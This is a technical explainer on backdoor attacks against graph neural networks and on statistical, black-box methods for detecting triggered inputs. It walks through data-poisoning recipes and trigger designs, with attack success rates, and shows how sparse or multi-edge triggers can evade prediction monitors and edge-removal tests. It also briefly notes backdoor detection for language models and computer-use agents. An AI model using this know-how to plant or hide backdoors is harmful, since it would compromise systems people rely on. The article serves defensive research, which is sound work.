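# Detecting backdoor triggers in graph neural networks from their predictions

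## Graph backdoors and what a black-box defender can observe

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which consist of nodes joined by edges. The nodes may be people, payments or atoms, and typical uses include fraud detection, malware analysis and drug discovery. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in such a model, usually through its training data. When an input contains a trigger, a small pattern of nodes, edges or features, the model predicts the class the attacker chose, known as the target class. On all other inputs it performs normally, so an ordinary accuracy check does not expose the backdoor.

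Organisations often have an outside company train a GNN, then query the finished model as a service. The customer may only be able to submit graphs and see the model's predictions. Whether the customer can detect a triggered input from this output is largely a statistical question, but answering it starts with understanding how a GNN makes predictions.

### Message passing

Every node starts with features, a list of numbers that describe it. In each layer of the network, a node combines its neighbours' current numbers with its own, a step known as message passing. *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses the graph convolutional network (GCN) as its example. A GCN takes a plain average of these numbers, then applies a simple non-linear function.

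In a social network of four accounts, each account has a single feature, with the value 1 for A, 3 for B, 5 for C and 9 for D. A is linked to B and C, and C is also linked to D. This example leaves out the non-linear function and the weights that a real model learns, and keeps only the averaging. After one layer, A has the value (1 + 3 + 5) / 3 = 3. Someone then attaches a new account T, with the value 21, only to A.

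| Account | Start | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 1, with T | Layer 2, with T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 3.33 | 7.5 | 6.38 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 4.75 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| D | 9 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

A's own feature is still 1, but its value after the first layer has more than doubled. By the second layer the change has reached B and C, which have no direct link to T. D, three steps away from T, keeps its old value. In a network with K layers, a node can influence others at most K steps away. An attacker may therefore be able to change the prediction for A by linking a fake account to it, without touching A's profile.

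Yang, Li and Li (2024), in *Graph Neural Backdoor*, a survey of the field, write the general step as

$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(W^{(l)} \cdot \phi\left(h_v^{(l)}, \{h_u^{(l)} : u \in N(v)\}\right)\right)$$

Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is the representation of node $v$ at layer $l$, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, $\phi$ is the rule for combining them (an average, a maximum or a weighted sum), $W^{(l)}$ holds the learned weights and $\sigma$ is the non-linear function.

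The steps after the last layer depend on the task. In node classification, the model labels each node from its final representation, for instance marking every account in one large network as fake or genuine. In edge classification, it joins the representations of two nodes, along with any features of the edge between them, and labels the edge. Graph classification adds a readout step, which pools all the node representations into one vector for the whole graph. For road traffic, *Exploring Graph Neural Backdoors in Vehicular Networks* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives changes in vehicle speed as a node-level prediction, traffic flow as an edge-level one and congested areas as a graph-level one.

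The task matters to a defender because it affects how much of the input the trigger takes up. In graph classification, the input is often small and self-contained, and the trigger can be a fair part of it. In node classification, the trigger is attached to one node in a large network. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026), which presents a defence for finding trigger nodes and their victims, identifies node-level backdoors as a particular concern in social networks because a local attachment can leave the network's overall shape and most of its statistics unchanged.

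### One attack, from training data to triggered input

The attack usually placed first in this literature comes from *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021), which presents it as the first backdoor attack on GNNs. *Graph Backdoor* (Xi, Pang and colleagues, 2020) makes the same claim for its own attack, though the survey by Yang and colleagues credits Zhang's group with the initial investigation.

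The threat model makes modest assumptions about what the attacker wants and can do. The attacker can tamper with some of the training graphs and their labels, which is realistic where users supply the data, and can later insert the trigger into a graph of their own. They don't need to know what kind of GNN the victim trains, but the finished model must stay accurate on clean graphs, because an owner who saw poor accuracy on a validation set might never deploy it.

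One of the three datasets contains 1,481 Twitter accounts, each represented as a graph of the user, their followers and followees, and the ties among them. The model classifies each graph as fake or genuine. The attacker wants fake accounts to pass, so "genuine" is the target class. Zhang and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training graphs, about fifty. In each, they picked 13 nodes at random, replaced the connections among them with the trigger, a randomly generated subgraph, and set the label to "genuine". The average graph has 63 nodes. They then trained the model as usual, and it learned to associate the trigger with the "genuine" label because all the poisoned graphs shared both. When they inserted the trigger into the graphs of fake accounts at test time, the model labelled most of them genuine.

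The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. On Twitter it was 0.82. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. It was 0.69, compared with 0.71 for a model trained without poisoned data, and a gap that small is unlikely to raise suspicion. (Zhang and colleagues call the 0.69 figure "backdoor accuracy" and reserve "clean accuracy" for the unpoisoned model.)

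The success rate needs a baseline, though, because a classifier that is right about 70% of the time already lets some fake accounts through. Zhang and colleagues measured how often graphs from other classes received the target label under four conditions. The Bitcoin dataset contains licit and illicit transactions, and COLLAB contains researchers' collaboration networks, which the model classifies by field of physics.

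| Where the trigger was present | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Training graphs only | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Test graphs only | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Both | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

In the third row, on COLLAB, the trigger doubled the share of target-class predictions from a model with no backdoor. Rewiring a fifth of a graph is a large disturbance, and a clean model may well change its prediction. A prediction that changes when part of the graph is added or removed is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor until the defender knows how often this happens with clean models and clean graphs.

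The defender also cannot count on seeing the same pattern twice. When Zhang and colleagues generated a new random subgraph for every poisoned graph and every test graph, keeping only size and density constant, the attack's success rate on Twitter was still 0.81. Triggers worked less well when they came from random-graph models that imitate natural networks, and on Twitter the success rate dipped when the trigger's density matched that of the surrounding graphs. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model's difficulty in telling such a trigger from normal structure.

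Three later attacks recur throughout the literature on detection. GTA (Xi and colleagues) tailors the trigger's structure and features to each input graph. UGBA (Dai and colleagues) uses triggers whose features closely resemble those of the node they attach to, which defeats filters that cut links between dissimilar nodes. DPGBA, introduced in *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), uses in-distribution triggers, whose features are statistically close to those of clean data, so outlier detectors tend to miss them.

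### Levels of access

A defender with the least access sees only the predicted label, such as "genuine". One who also sees class probabilities, such as "genuine 0.93, fake 0.07", can notice the probability of "genuine" falling from 0.93 to 0.61 even though the label stays the same. A defender with the training data can search it for poisoned examples or train a new model. For example, in *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* (2025), the defender trains a node classifier on the poisoned graph without knowing which nodes the attacker tampered with or which class is the target. A defender with access to the model's parameters can examine its internal representations and repair the model. *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* (2025) describes one such repair, which fine-tunes the backdoored model on a small clean set and then uses the result as a teacher to realign the original.

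From here on, a black-box detector is one that can query the model and receive labels or probabilities, but has neither the parameters nor the training data. It may still have a calibration set, a collection of inputs known to be clean. For example, a bank that rents a fraud model could own a few hundred transaction graphs that its investigators have cleared. Some authors use a stricter definition. Yang and colleagues also rule out the use of available sample graphs when they set out black-box detection as a goal.

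Defences also differ in what they do. Model-level detection decides whether a model has a backdoor, which helps a buyer who can still refuse the model. Input-level detection decides whether a particular graph carries a trigger, so that an operator can hold that graph back and investigate who sent it. Suppression changes how the model makes its prediction to try to stop the trigger from working, but does not report an attack.

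Zhang and colleagues tested a form of suppression against their own attack. Their defence makes many copies of the test graph, keeps only a random sample of node pairs in each, and takes a majority vote over the predictions. If the trigger is small, most copies contain little of it. On Twitter, the vote reduced the attack success rate to 0.35, with a clean accuracy of 0.69, when the classifier had also been trained on subsampled graphs. With an ordinarily trained classifier, the success rate was 0.97 and the clean accuracy 0.43. A customer who can only send queries cannot control how the model was trained, so she cannot use the version that works. The vote also lowered the success rate by less than 0.01 once the trigger spanned 30% of the average graph.

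Very few published GNN defences are black-box. The survey by Yang and colleagues tabulates more than twenty attacks and three defences, and all three defences require sample data together with access to the model or its training. Although the survey calls monitoring prediction anomalies and statistical tests "common" black-box strategies, it gives no GNN example of either. It lists black-box detection as a direction for future work and suggests that researchers borrow from computer vision. Even a 2024 defence with "black-box" in its title does not qualify, since the survey marks it as needing access to training and *GraphProt* (2025) describes it as using details of the model's structure for fine-tuning. *GraphProt* does qualify, since it needs only the input graph and a limited number of queries, but it suppresses triggers without flagging the graphs that contain them. Detecting a trigger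 in a single graph from queries alone remains the least developed case.

### The vocabulary of testing

Suppose a platform runs the backdoored Twitter classifier of Zhang and colleagues. Human reviewers have confirmed that ten accounts are fake, but the classifier has labelled seven of them genuine. The platform wants to know whether these seven errors are due to chance or a sign of triggers.

The null hypothesis is the dull explanation, here that none of the ten accounts carries a trigger. Under it, each account has a 0.28 chance of coming out as genuine, the figure that Zhang and colleagues measured for clean graphs on a backdoored model. (A real platform would have to estimate this from a calibration set.) The test statistic is the number on which the decision rests, in this case the count of "genuine" labels among the ten. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds,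 of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If the ten outcomes are independent, it is

$$p = \sum_{k=7}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.28^{k}\, 0.72^{10-k} \approx 0.007$$

Seven or more "genuine" labels would therefore appear in about 7 of every 1,000 clean groups of ten accounts. The probability that the accounts are clean is a different figure, because it also depends on how common triggers are.

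The platform needs to fix a rule beforehand, such as raising an alarm when six or more of the ten accounts pass as genuine. This rule has a false-positive rate, the share of clean cases that set off the alarm, of 3.4%. Lowering the threshold to five would raise that rate to 11.8%. Power is the probability of an alarm when triggers are present. If all ten accounts carry a trigger, and each passes as genuine with the measured probability of 0.82, the power is 98%. If the attacker puts triggers on only three of the accounts, the power of the same rule drops to 21%.

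The method does not work on a single account. The count can only be 0 or 1, and a clean fake account is classified as genuine 28% of the time, so even the most suspicious label has a p-value of 0.28, too high to raise an alarm at any sensible threshold. An input-level detector therefore needs more measurements from the same graph, whether from class probabilities, further queries on altered copies, or the graph's structure. *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Defense* uses structure. Its method, TCF, runs three structural tests on each node and combines the results under a p-value rule that controls the false-positive rate. It then trains a detector on clean subgraphs, and later removes a suspicious subgraph only if the deletion flips the model's prediction. Because the detector needs clean subgraphs for training, query access alone would not be enough to run TCF.

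## Monitoring the distribution of predictions over many inputs

A platform can learn almost nothing about an account from one "genuine" label, but it can detect a change across thousands of labels. The simplest black-box monitor keeps the model's predictions from a period the operator trusts and compares recent predictions with them. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026), a paper on managing deployed models, uses this arrangement, with a fixed store of reference inputs and a second store of only the latest inputs. If an attacker starts sending triggered inputs, the target class should make up a larger share of the recent predictions than of the trusted ones.

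*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) tried a cruder check, which looked for a class with suspiciously many labels in the training data. The check failed because the clean classes were already very uneven in size. A monitor avoids this problem by comparing each class's share of predictions with its share during a trusted period. That period must be free of triggers, though, or they become part of the baseline.

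### Three tests on the outputs

Suppose a classifier has ten classes and gave each of them 1,000 of its 10,000 predictions in the trusted period. In the latest 1,000 predictions, one class has risen from an expected 100 to 126, and the other nine have shrunk evenly. Pearson's chi-square test compares each observed count $O_{ij}$, for period $i$ and class $j$, with the count $E_{ij}$ expected if the class shares were the same in both periods:

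$$X^2 = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \frac{(O_{ij} - E_{ij})^2}{E_{ij}}$$

Here $X^2$ is 6.69. With ten classes, chance alone produces a value at least this large about two-thirds of the time, so the test does not flag the change. Comparing only the class that rose with all the others combined would give the same statistic but a p-value of 0.01. The full test has less power because it checks for any change in the ten shares, while a backdoor raises one of them. An operator who doesn't know the target class can test each class for a rise at a tenth of the usual level (0.005 instead of 0.05), which is called the Bonferroni correction. The rise to 126 is just significant at that level, with a one-sided p-value of 0.0049.

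Class counts ignore confidence, the probability the model gives to its top class. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test can compare confidence between the two periods. If $F(z)$ is the share of inputs with confidence of at most $z$, the test statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

$$Z = \sup_z \left|F_{\text{trusted}}(z) - F_{\text{recent}}(z)\right|$$

With 10,000 trusted and 1,000 recent predictions, the KS distance must reach about 0.045 to be significant at the 5% level. If 2.6% of the recent inputs carry a trigger, they can shift the underlying cumulative distribution by at most 0.026, however extreme their confidence, so the test will usually miss them. The test also ignores which class the model is confident about, and it can give a small distance for two distributions that barely overlap if their values interleave.

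Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole vectors of class probabilities. It needs a kernel $\kappa$, a function that scores two vectors near 1 if they are alike and near 0 if they are far apart. For $m$ trusted vectors $x$ and $n$ recent vectors $x'$, the estimate is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{m^2-m}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\kappa(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n^2-n}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\kappa(x'_i,x'_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\kappa(x_i,x'_j)$$

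The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) adds the average similarity within each period and subtracts twice the average similarity between the periods. To obtain a p-value, the operator repeatedly shuffles the prediction vectors between the periods and counts how often the shuffled value is at least as large as the real one. MMD can detect a change in how probabilities occur together, such as a new second choice accompanying a particular first choice, even when the distribution of each class's probabilities looks unchanged. Its sensitivity depends heavily on the kernel, the function that measures similarity. Earlier work had found that MMD missed adversarial inputs, which an attacker alters slightly to cause errors. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) traced those failures to using a weak kernel and overlooking both the test's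 power and dependence between samples.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared all three tests on image classifiers. It simulated changes such as noise, rotation and missing classes, and recorded how often each test detected them at the 5% significance level.

| Test | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square on predicted classes | 22% | 46% | 57% |
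| KS on each class probability, with Bonferroni | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on probability vectors | 35% | 50% | not run |

These are averages over very different changes, so they don't give the power against a trigger. Two of the more detailed results are closer to the backdoor case. When the change affected only 10% of inputs, the KS method detected it 54% of the time with 1,000 inputs. When Rabanser and colleagues removed images of one class, which alters the class shares and little else, the detection rate was 40%. They also state that the approach is not a defence against worst-case attacks, because inputs can change while the outputs stay the same. Access to the model's internals helps. *MAGDiff* (2023), which compares patterns of internal activation, outperformed output-only detection on image data, often by a wide margin.

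### How many triggered inputs it takes

The number of triggers needed for an alarm is easiest to calculate when the operator knows which class to watch. Suppose the target class normally takes 10% of predictions, the test is one-sided at the 5% level, and the operator wants 80% power. In a clean batch of 1,000, the count for this class has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1000 \times 0.1 \times 0.9} = 9.49$. The alarm threshold is therefore

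$$100 + 1.645 \times 9.49 = 115.6$$

Now suppose $k$ of the 1,000 inputs carry a trigger that always works. All of them go to the target class, along with 10% of the rest, so the expected count is $k + 0.1(1000 - k) = 100 + 0.9k$. For 80% power, it must lie 0.842 standard deviations above the threshold:

$$100 + 0.9k = 115.6 + 0.842\sqrt{0.09\,(1000-k)}$$

The solution is $k \approx 26$. If the trigger works 82% of the time, as it did in the Twitter attack of Zhang and colleagues, $k$ rises to 33. If the trigger always works but the operator monitors ten classes with a Bonferroni correction, $k$ is 36.

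The 10% baseline favours the defender. In fraud detection, the attacker usually wants the model to predict the common class. If 90% of predictions are already "genuine", each triggered input raises the expected number of "genuine" predictions by only 0.1, and the same calculation gives about 226 triggered inputs per 1,000.

A patient attacker can also spread the triggers out. If each input has a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying one, a target class that normally takes 10% of predictions rises to $0.1 \times 0.999 + 0.001 = 0.1009$. The sample-size formula for a one-sided test of a proportion, given in SAS's *The POWER Procedure*, a statistical software manual, yields

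$$N = \left(\frac{0.842\sqrt{0.1009 \times 0.8991} + 1.645\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9}}{0.1009 - 0.1}\right)^2 \approx \left(\frac{0.747}{0.0009}\right)^2 \approx 690{,}000$$

A platform that classifies 1,000 accounts a day would take almost two years to collect that many predictions, and by then it would have classified about 690 triggered inputs. Halving the share of triggered inputs roughly quadruples the sample needed.

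All of these figures assume independent predictions, which is doubtful for nodes in one network because neighbours share much of their input. If the nodes come in groups of 20 and predictions within a group have a correlation of only 0.05, the variance of the count nearly doubles. A test designed to have a 5% false-positive rate then has a rate of about 12%.

### What an alarm could mean

An alarm is evidence that the predictions have changed, which can happen without an attack. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018), which introduced black-box shift detection, describes a hypothetical model that finds pneumonia in 0.1% of chest X-rays in late summer and 5% in January because more patients have the disease.

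Lipton and colleagues prove that a test on predictions is enough to detect a change in class frequencies under two main conditions. Members of each class must look the same as before, and the model's typical output for each class must not be a mixture of its typical outputs for the others. Triggered inputs violate the first condition, since a fake account with a trigger looks different from other fake accounts. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that the monitor will notice them. They also use the predictions to estimate the new class frequencies and retrain the model to match. During an attack, this correction would be harmful because it would treat the triggered inputs as genuine members of the target class and make the model favour that class even more.

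New users, like seasonal changes, can shift the distribution of predictions without any attack. A platform that opens in another country may receive many genuine accounts with unfamiliar patterns of friendship, and Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, warn that a backdoor defence may mistake such harmless group differences for malicious behaviour. In a graph, new links can also shift the predictions for existing nodes. *Structural Alignment Improves Graph Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) distinguishes changes in node features, connections between classes, class frequencies and the number of links per node, each of which affects a GNN differently.

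Some detectable changes are harmless. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference between the standard training and test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, but this made no practical difference to the classifier.

An operator can start to separate these causes by checking when the change began and where it came from. A rise that also occurred last winter, or that began when the platform opened in a new country, plausibly has an innocent cause. A rise confined to a few recent senders is more suspicious. Neither pattern is conclusive, because attackers can use many accounts, and *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) points out that malicious data may arrive during a real change.

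Checking true labels is more informative. In the batch with 26 triggered inputs, the model assigns about 123 inputs to the target class, so a random sample of 30 from these would contain about six with triggers. Most of the extra predictions will be correct if the class has become more common, but they will be wrong if triggers caused them. Rabanser and colleagues propose a more targeted check that trains a second classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones, then sends the most distinctive new ones for labelling. This requires access to the inputs but not to the model's parameters.

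Errors alone don't prove an attack, since a model can also fail on unfamiliar but honest users. The operator could send the same inputs to a model from an unrelated supplier, trained on different data. A natural change in the inputs should often affect both models, while a planted trigger should have its full effect only on the backdoored one. However, a large trigger can also sway a clean model, as it did on COLLAB, so the operator would still need to examine the remaining suspicious inputs individually.

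### Testing a stream

A live service has to repeat the test as predictions arrive, so false alarms add up. If the tests are independent, a daily test at the 5% level has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 clean days. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, a small study of input features, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days with no real change. With the same alarm threshold for every batch size, the population stability index, a common industry measure that compares histograms, raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 but on only 1.6 days on average with batches of 200. In *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, Cobb and Van Looveren (2023) argue that operators must be able to set the rate of false alarms, since a person has to respond to each one.

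Sequential tests are designed for repeated looks at the data. The best known is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up small deviations that would be unremarkable on their own. If $z_t$ is the number of standard deviations by which batch $t$ exceeds its expected count, the running score is

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - c)$$

The constant $c$, called the slack, keeps ordinary variation from building up in the score, and the monitor raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. For example, with $c = 0.5$ and $h = 4$, suppose the target class has counts of 108, 97, 113, 115, 112, 114 and 113 in seven batches of 1,000. None exceeds the single-batch threshold of 115.6. The CUSUM score is 0.34 after the first batch and 0 after the second, then rises to 0.87, 1.95, 2.72, 3.69 and 4.56, and the last value sets off the alarm. The score's last return to zero also gives an estimate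 of when the change began, which here is just after the second batch.

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. If ten inputs in every batch of 1,000 carry a trigger that always works, a standard approximation gives these averages:

| Threshold $h$ | Batches between false alarms | Batches until detection |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 119 | 7 |
| 4 | 338 | 9 |
| 5 | 938 | 11 |

At $h = 4$, about 90 triggered inputs arrive before the alarm. Testing each batch separately at the same false-alarm rate would take about 29 batches on average. *SafeDream* (2026), which uses CUSUM to detect attacks on chatbots, cites a 1986 proof by Moustakides that the method has the shortest delay for a given false-alarm rate. That proof assumes the distributions before and after the change are known, and a defender rarely knows the one after. CUSUM is also poor at detecting very rare triggers. If one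 input in 1,000 carries the trigger, the count rises by less than a tenth of a standard deviation per batch, well below the slack.

CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. Other sequential tests limit the chance of ever raising one. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) uses a martingale, a running score that does not grow on average while the distribution stays the same, and had false alarms in fewer than 1% of runs without a change. In a robotics test, it detected a misaligned camera after 21.8 time steps on average. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) applies similar mathematics to the model's errors, so harmless changes need not cause alarms. This requires some true labels, but they can arrive late.

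### Evidence from graphs

No published study appears to have tested these batch or stream monitors on a backdoored GNN. The closest work on graph backdoors examines one item at a time. *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training* (2024), for instance, compares each training graph with clean graphs on seven measures, one of which is prediction confidence. *STAR* (2026) uses CUSUM to find backdoors in language models, but it accumulates evidence over the words of one response.

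Research on change in graph streams mostly monitors the graphs themselves. *Concept Drift and Anomaly Detection in Graph Streams* (Zambon, Alippi and Livi, 2017) converts each graph into a vector and runs a standard change test on the vectors. The closest test of a prediction monitor is in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (Szandala and Raczkowski, 2026). They trained a GNN to classify Bitcoin transactions as licit or illicit, left it unchanged, and tracked the rate at which it predicted each class, using a test closely related to CUSUM. After a darknet market shut down partway through the data, the model began to miss the new illicit transactions, which looked different from the old ones, but the monitor raised no alarm in any of 15 repetitions.

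A backdoor that makes illicit transactions pass as licit would cause the same kind of error. Licit transactions make up about 90% of the labelled data, which is the unfavourable baseline in the power calculation. In a separate experiment on synthetic graphs, Szandala and Raczkowski monitored graph structure instead of predictions. They used MMD to compare the number of links per node, and at its default threshold the test raised an alarm in 87% of the runs where the change was harmless.

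## Testing how a prediction changes when the input is perturbed

A monitor that watches many predictions usually needs dozens of triggered inputs before it raises an alarm. A defender can learn more from a single input by altering it, querying the model again and measuring how far the prediction moves. Researchers first tried this on images, where they treated a prediction that moved too little as the warning sign. The best-known version for graphs instead flags predictions that move too much.

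### The image test

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends each incoming image with a series of clean ones, usually 100. When a handwritten 8 was blended with other digits, the model's prediction varied with the digit added. The trigger was a small square in the corner of the image. If the 8 contained it, the square remained after blending and the model predicted 7, the target class, every time.

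The test statistic is the average entropy of the predictions, a measure of how unsure the model is:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c} y_{n,c}\,\log_2 y_{n,c}$$

Here $N$ is the number of blended copies and $y_{n,c}$ is the probability the model gives to class $c$ for copy $n$. The test flags an input when $H$ is low. The formula averages the uncertainty within each copy, although Gao and colleagues describe $H$ as the randomness of the predicted classes. If the model classified half the copies as 3 and half as 7, each with near certainty, $H$ would be close to zero. The test therefore relies on the model being unsure about blended clean images.

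The threshold comes from clean images alone. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, clean images had a mean score of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. Assuming a normal distribution, a 1% false-positive rate puts the threshold at about 0.28, and all 2,000 triggered images fell below it. On handwritten digits with the square trigger, the same false-positive rate let 1.85% of triggered images through. STRIP is a black-box detector that needs class probabilities and a stock of clean images. In a follow-up on text and audio, Gao (2019) reports that the detector missed 1.1% of triggered text inputs and 3.55% of triggered audio inputs at a 3% false-positive rate.

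STRIP assumes that the trigger works whatever else is in the image. Gao and colleagues tried a backdoor that responded to the trigger in only some classes. It worked on 98% of images from those classes, but on less than 20% of ships and trucks. They concede that STRIP is not effective against such backdoors when the defender has only clean images to set the threshold. In another experiment, the attacker trained the model so that triggered images scored much like clean ones, and the attack success rate was still 99.95%. But the scores of clean images rose above 3.0, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes, which would alert a careful defender.

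### Why the sign is reversed

A defender can overlay two images because they share a grid of pixels. Graphs have no common layout, and the simplest way to perturb one is to remove edges. Blending two images disrupts the rest of a triggered image but leaves the trigger working, so triggered predictions stay fixed while clean ones vary. Removing edges can have the opposite effect because it sometimes disconnects the trigger. The node then loses the connection that kept it in the target class, and its prediction changes sharply. A clean node's prediction changes little because the node usually has other neighbours that support the same prediction.

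The sign of a backdoor therefore depends on the perturbation. If a trigger has so many edges that random removal almost never disconnects it, the prediction should stay constant, as it does in STRIP. However, a constant prediction would be a poor warning sign on a graph, because clean predictions also tend to stay the same when edges are removed. It is informative in STRIP because blending alters the input enough to change clean predictions.

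*IDEA* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) combines two signs of a backdoor to protect AI agents that operate a computer by clicking on its screen. The detector swaps the user's instruction for another one, which should change a clean agent's decision considerably. It also blurs parts of the screen, which should matter much less unless one of them contains a trigger. Too small a response to the new instruction or too large a response to the blurring can raise an alarm. In the paper's tests, some triggers showed up mainly in the response to the new instruction and others mainly in the response to the blurring. The method needs the model's weights because it measures changes in the agent's internal state.

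### RIGBD step by step

*Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces RIGBD, the main edge-removal method for graphs. The same group designed DPGBA, one of the attacks they test it on. The defender wants to find any poisoned nodes in the training graph and train a safe classifier. RIGBD first trains a model on the graph as it is, so that the model learns the backdoor, then searches for nodes whose predictions depend on the backdoor.

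One obvious approach is to remove each node's edges one at a time and measure how its prediction changes. The group tried this on OGB-arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 computer-science papers in 40 fields. Removing an edge to a trigger changed the prediction far more than removing a clean edge. The approach failed when two edges joined the trigger to its target, because removing one left them connected by the other. It also took 42.56 seconds, compared with 0.09 seconds for RIGBD.

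RIGBD drops every edge in the graph independently with probability $\beta$, recomputes all the predictions, and repeats this $K$ times. Node $i$ receives the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{KL}\left(p_i,\, p_i^{k}\right), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p,q) = \sum_c p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

where $p_i$ holds the class probabilities on the full graph and $p_i^k$ those in run $k$. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree, and large when a class that was likely on the full graph becomes unlikely.

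Suppose a model with two classes gives a triggered node a 0.95 probability of being in the target class, and disconnecting the trigger lowers this to 0.10. The divergence is 1.99. For a clean node whose probability falls from 0.95 to 0.90, it is 0.017. Adding the divergences over 20 runs gives the clean node a score of 0.33. A node that loses its trigger in ten of those runs and otherwise behaves like the clean node scores about 20.

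The model used for scoring ignores each node's own features and averages only those of its neighbours. In the earlier four-account network, A has the value 1 and its neighbours B and C have 3 and 5. If A is included, the average is 3, and removing one of its two links changes this to 2 or 3, which is 2.5 on average, because A's own value then counts for more. Without A, the average is 4, and removing one link gives 3 or 5, which still averages 4. Leaving out the node's own features therefore prevents a systematic shift unrelated to triggers. If a run removes all of a node's edges, RIGBD restores them for that run.

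To set the threshold, RIGBD ranks the labelled training nodes by score and takes the label of the top node as the target class. It then goes down the list until two nodes in a row have other labels, and flags every node above that pair. If T is the target class and the ranked labels are T, T, T, X, T, T, X, Y, it flags the first six nodes, including the fourth, which is labelled X and is probably clean.

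This rule needs neither a calibration set nor a chosen false-positive rate, but the number of clean nodes it flags depends on how common the target class is. Suppose the poisoned nodes are all at the top, and the labels of the clean nodes below them are in random order. With 40 equally common classes, the rule flags 0.08 clean nodes on average before it stops. In a fraud dataset where 90% of labels are "genuine" and the attacker's target is "genuine", it would flag about 108, because two "fake" labels in a row are rare.

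RIGBD then trains a new classifier on the unflagged nodes as usual and trains it to assign a lower probability to the target class for the flagged nodes.

### What the theorems cover

The method's three theorems assume that a node's features come from a distribution that depends on its class, and that the features are independent and bounded.

According to the first theorem, randomly dropping edges leaves a clean node's expected representation unchanged after one layer, before the non-linear function is applied. The node's own features are left out for this reason. The proof treats the number of remaining edges as always equal to its expected value, so it is partly an approximation.

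The second limits how far a clean node's representation is likely to stray from that expectation in a single run:

$$P\left(\lVert h_i^k - \mathbb{E}[h_i]\rVert_2 \ge t\right) \le 2M \exp\left(-\frac{d_i^k\, t^2}{2\rho^2 B^2 M}\right)$$

Here $d_i^k$ is the number of neighbours left in run $k$, $M$ is the number of features, $B$ is the bound on their values, and $\rho$ is the most that the layer's weights can stretch a vector. The proof also assumes that every node has the same number of neighbours. More neighbours make the limit tighter, which supports the intuition that well-connected clean nodes are stable, but the guarantee is very weak. With the 128 features per node in OGB-arxiv, and $B$ and $\rho$ both equal to 1, a node would need to keep about 1,420 neighbours before the formula gave a probability below 1 for a deviation of size 1. The average paper in OGB-arxiv has about 14 links.

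According to the third theorem, if a trigger is connected to its target by one edge, the prediction changes greatly in $K\beta$ runs on average. This is the expected number of runs in which that edge is dropped. The result rests on the assumption that dropping the edge changes the prediction greatly, which the experiments support. None of the theorems gives a false-positive rate or a probability of detection.

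### Triggers with several edges

With $\beta = 0.5$ and $K = 20$, the settings in the main experiments, a trigger with one edge to its target is disconnected in ten of the 20 runs on average. A trigger with $m$ edges to its target is disconnected only if all of them disappear in the same run, which has probability $0.5^m$.

| Edges from trigger to target | Runs with trigger fully detached, on average | Chance of at least one such run |
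|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 5 | 99.7% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 93% |
| 4 | 1.25 | 72% |
| 5 | 0.63 | 47% |

More runs would help only partly. A defender needs 95 runs for a 95% chance of detaching a five-edge trigger at least once, and the sum would then include ordinary variation from the other 94 or so. A statistic based on the few largest changes might better detect a trigger that detaches in only one run. Raising $\beta$ to 0.9 would detach the five-edge trigger in 59% of runs, but would also leave clean nodes with a tenth of their edges.

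The table may understate how well the test works, because losing only some of its edges could also weaken a trigger. Zhang and colleagues tested triggers with two edges on OGB-arxiv and found that most poisoned nodes still had high scores. They do not report results for triggers with five edges.

### Detection results

The main experiments cover six datasets. On OGB-arxiv, the attacker poisoned 565 nodes with triggers of up to three nodes each. Recall is the share of poisoned nodes that RIGBD flagged, and precision is the share of flagged nodes that were poisoned.

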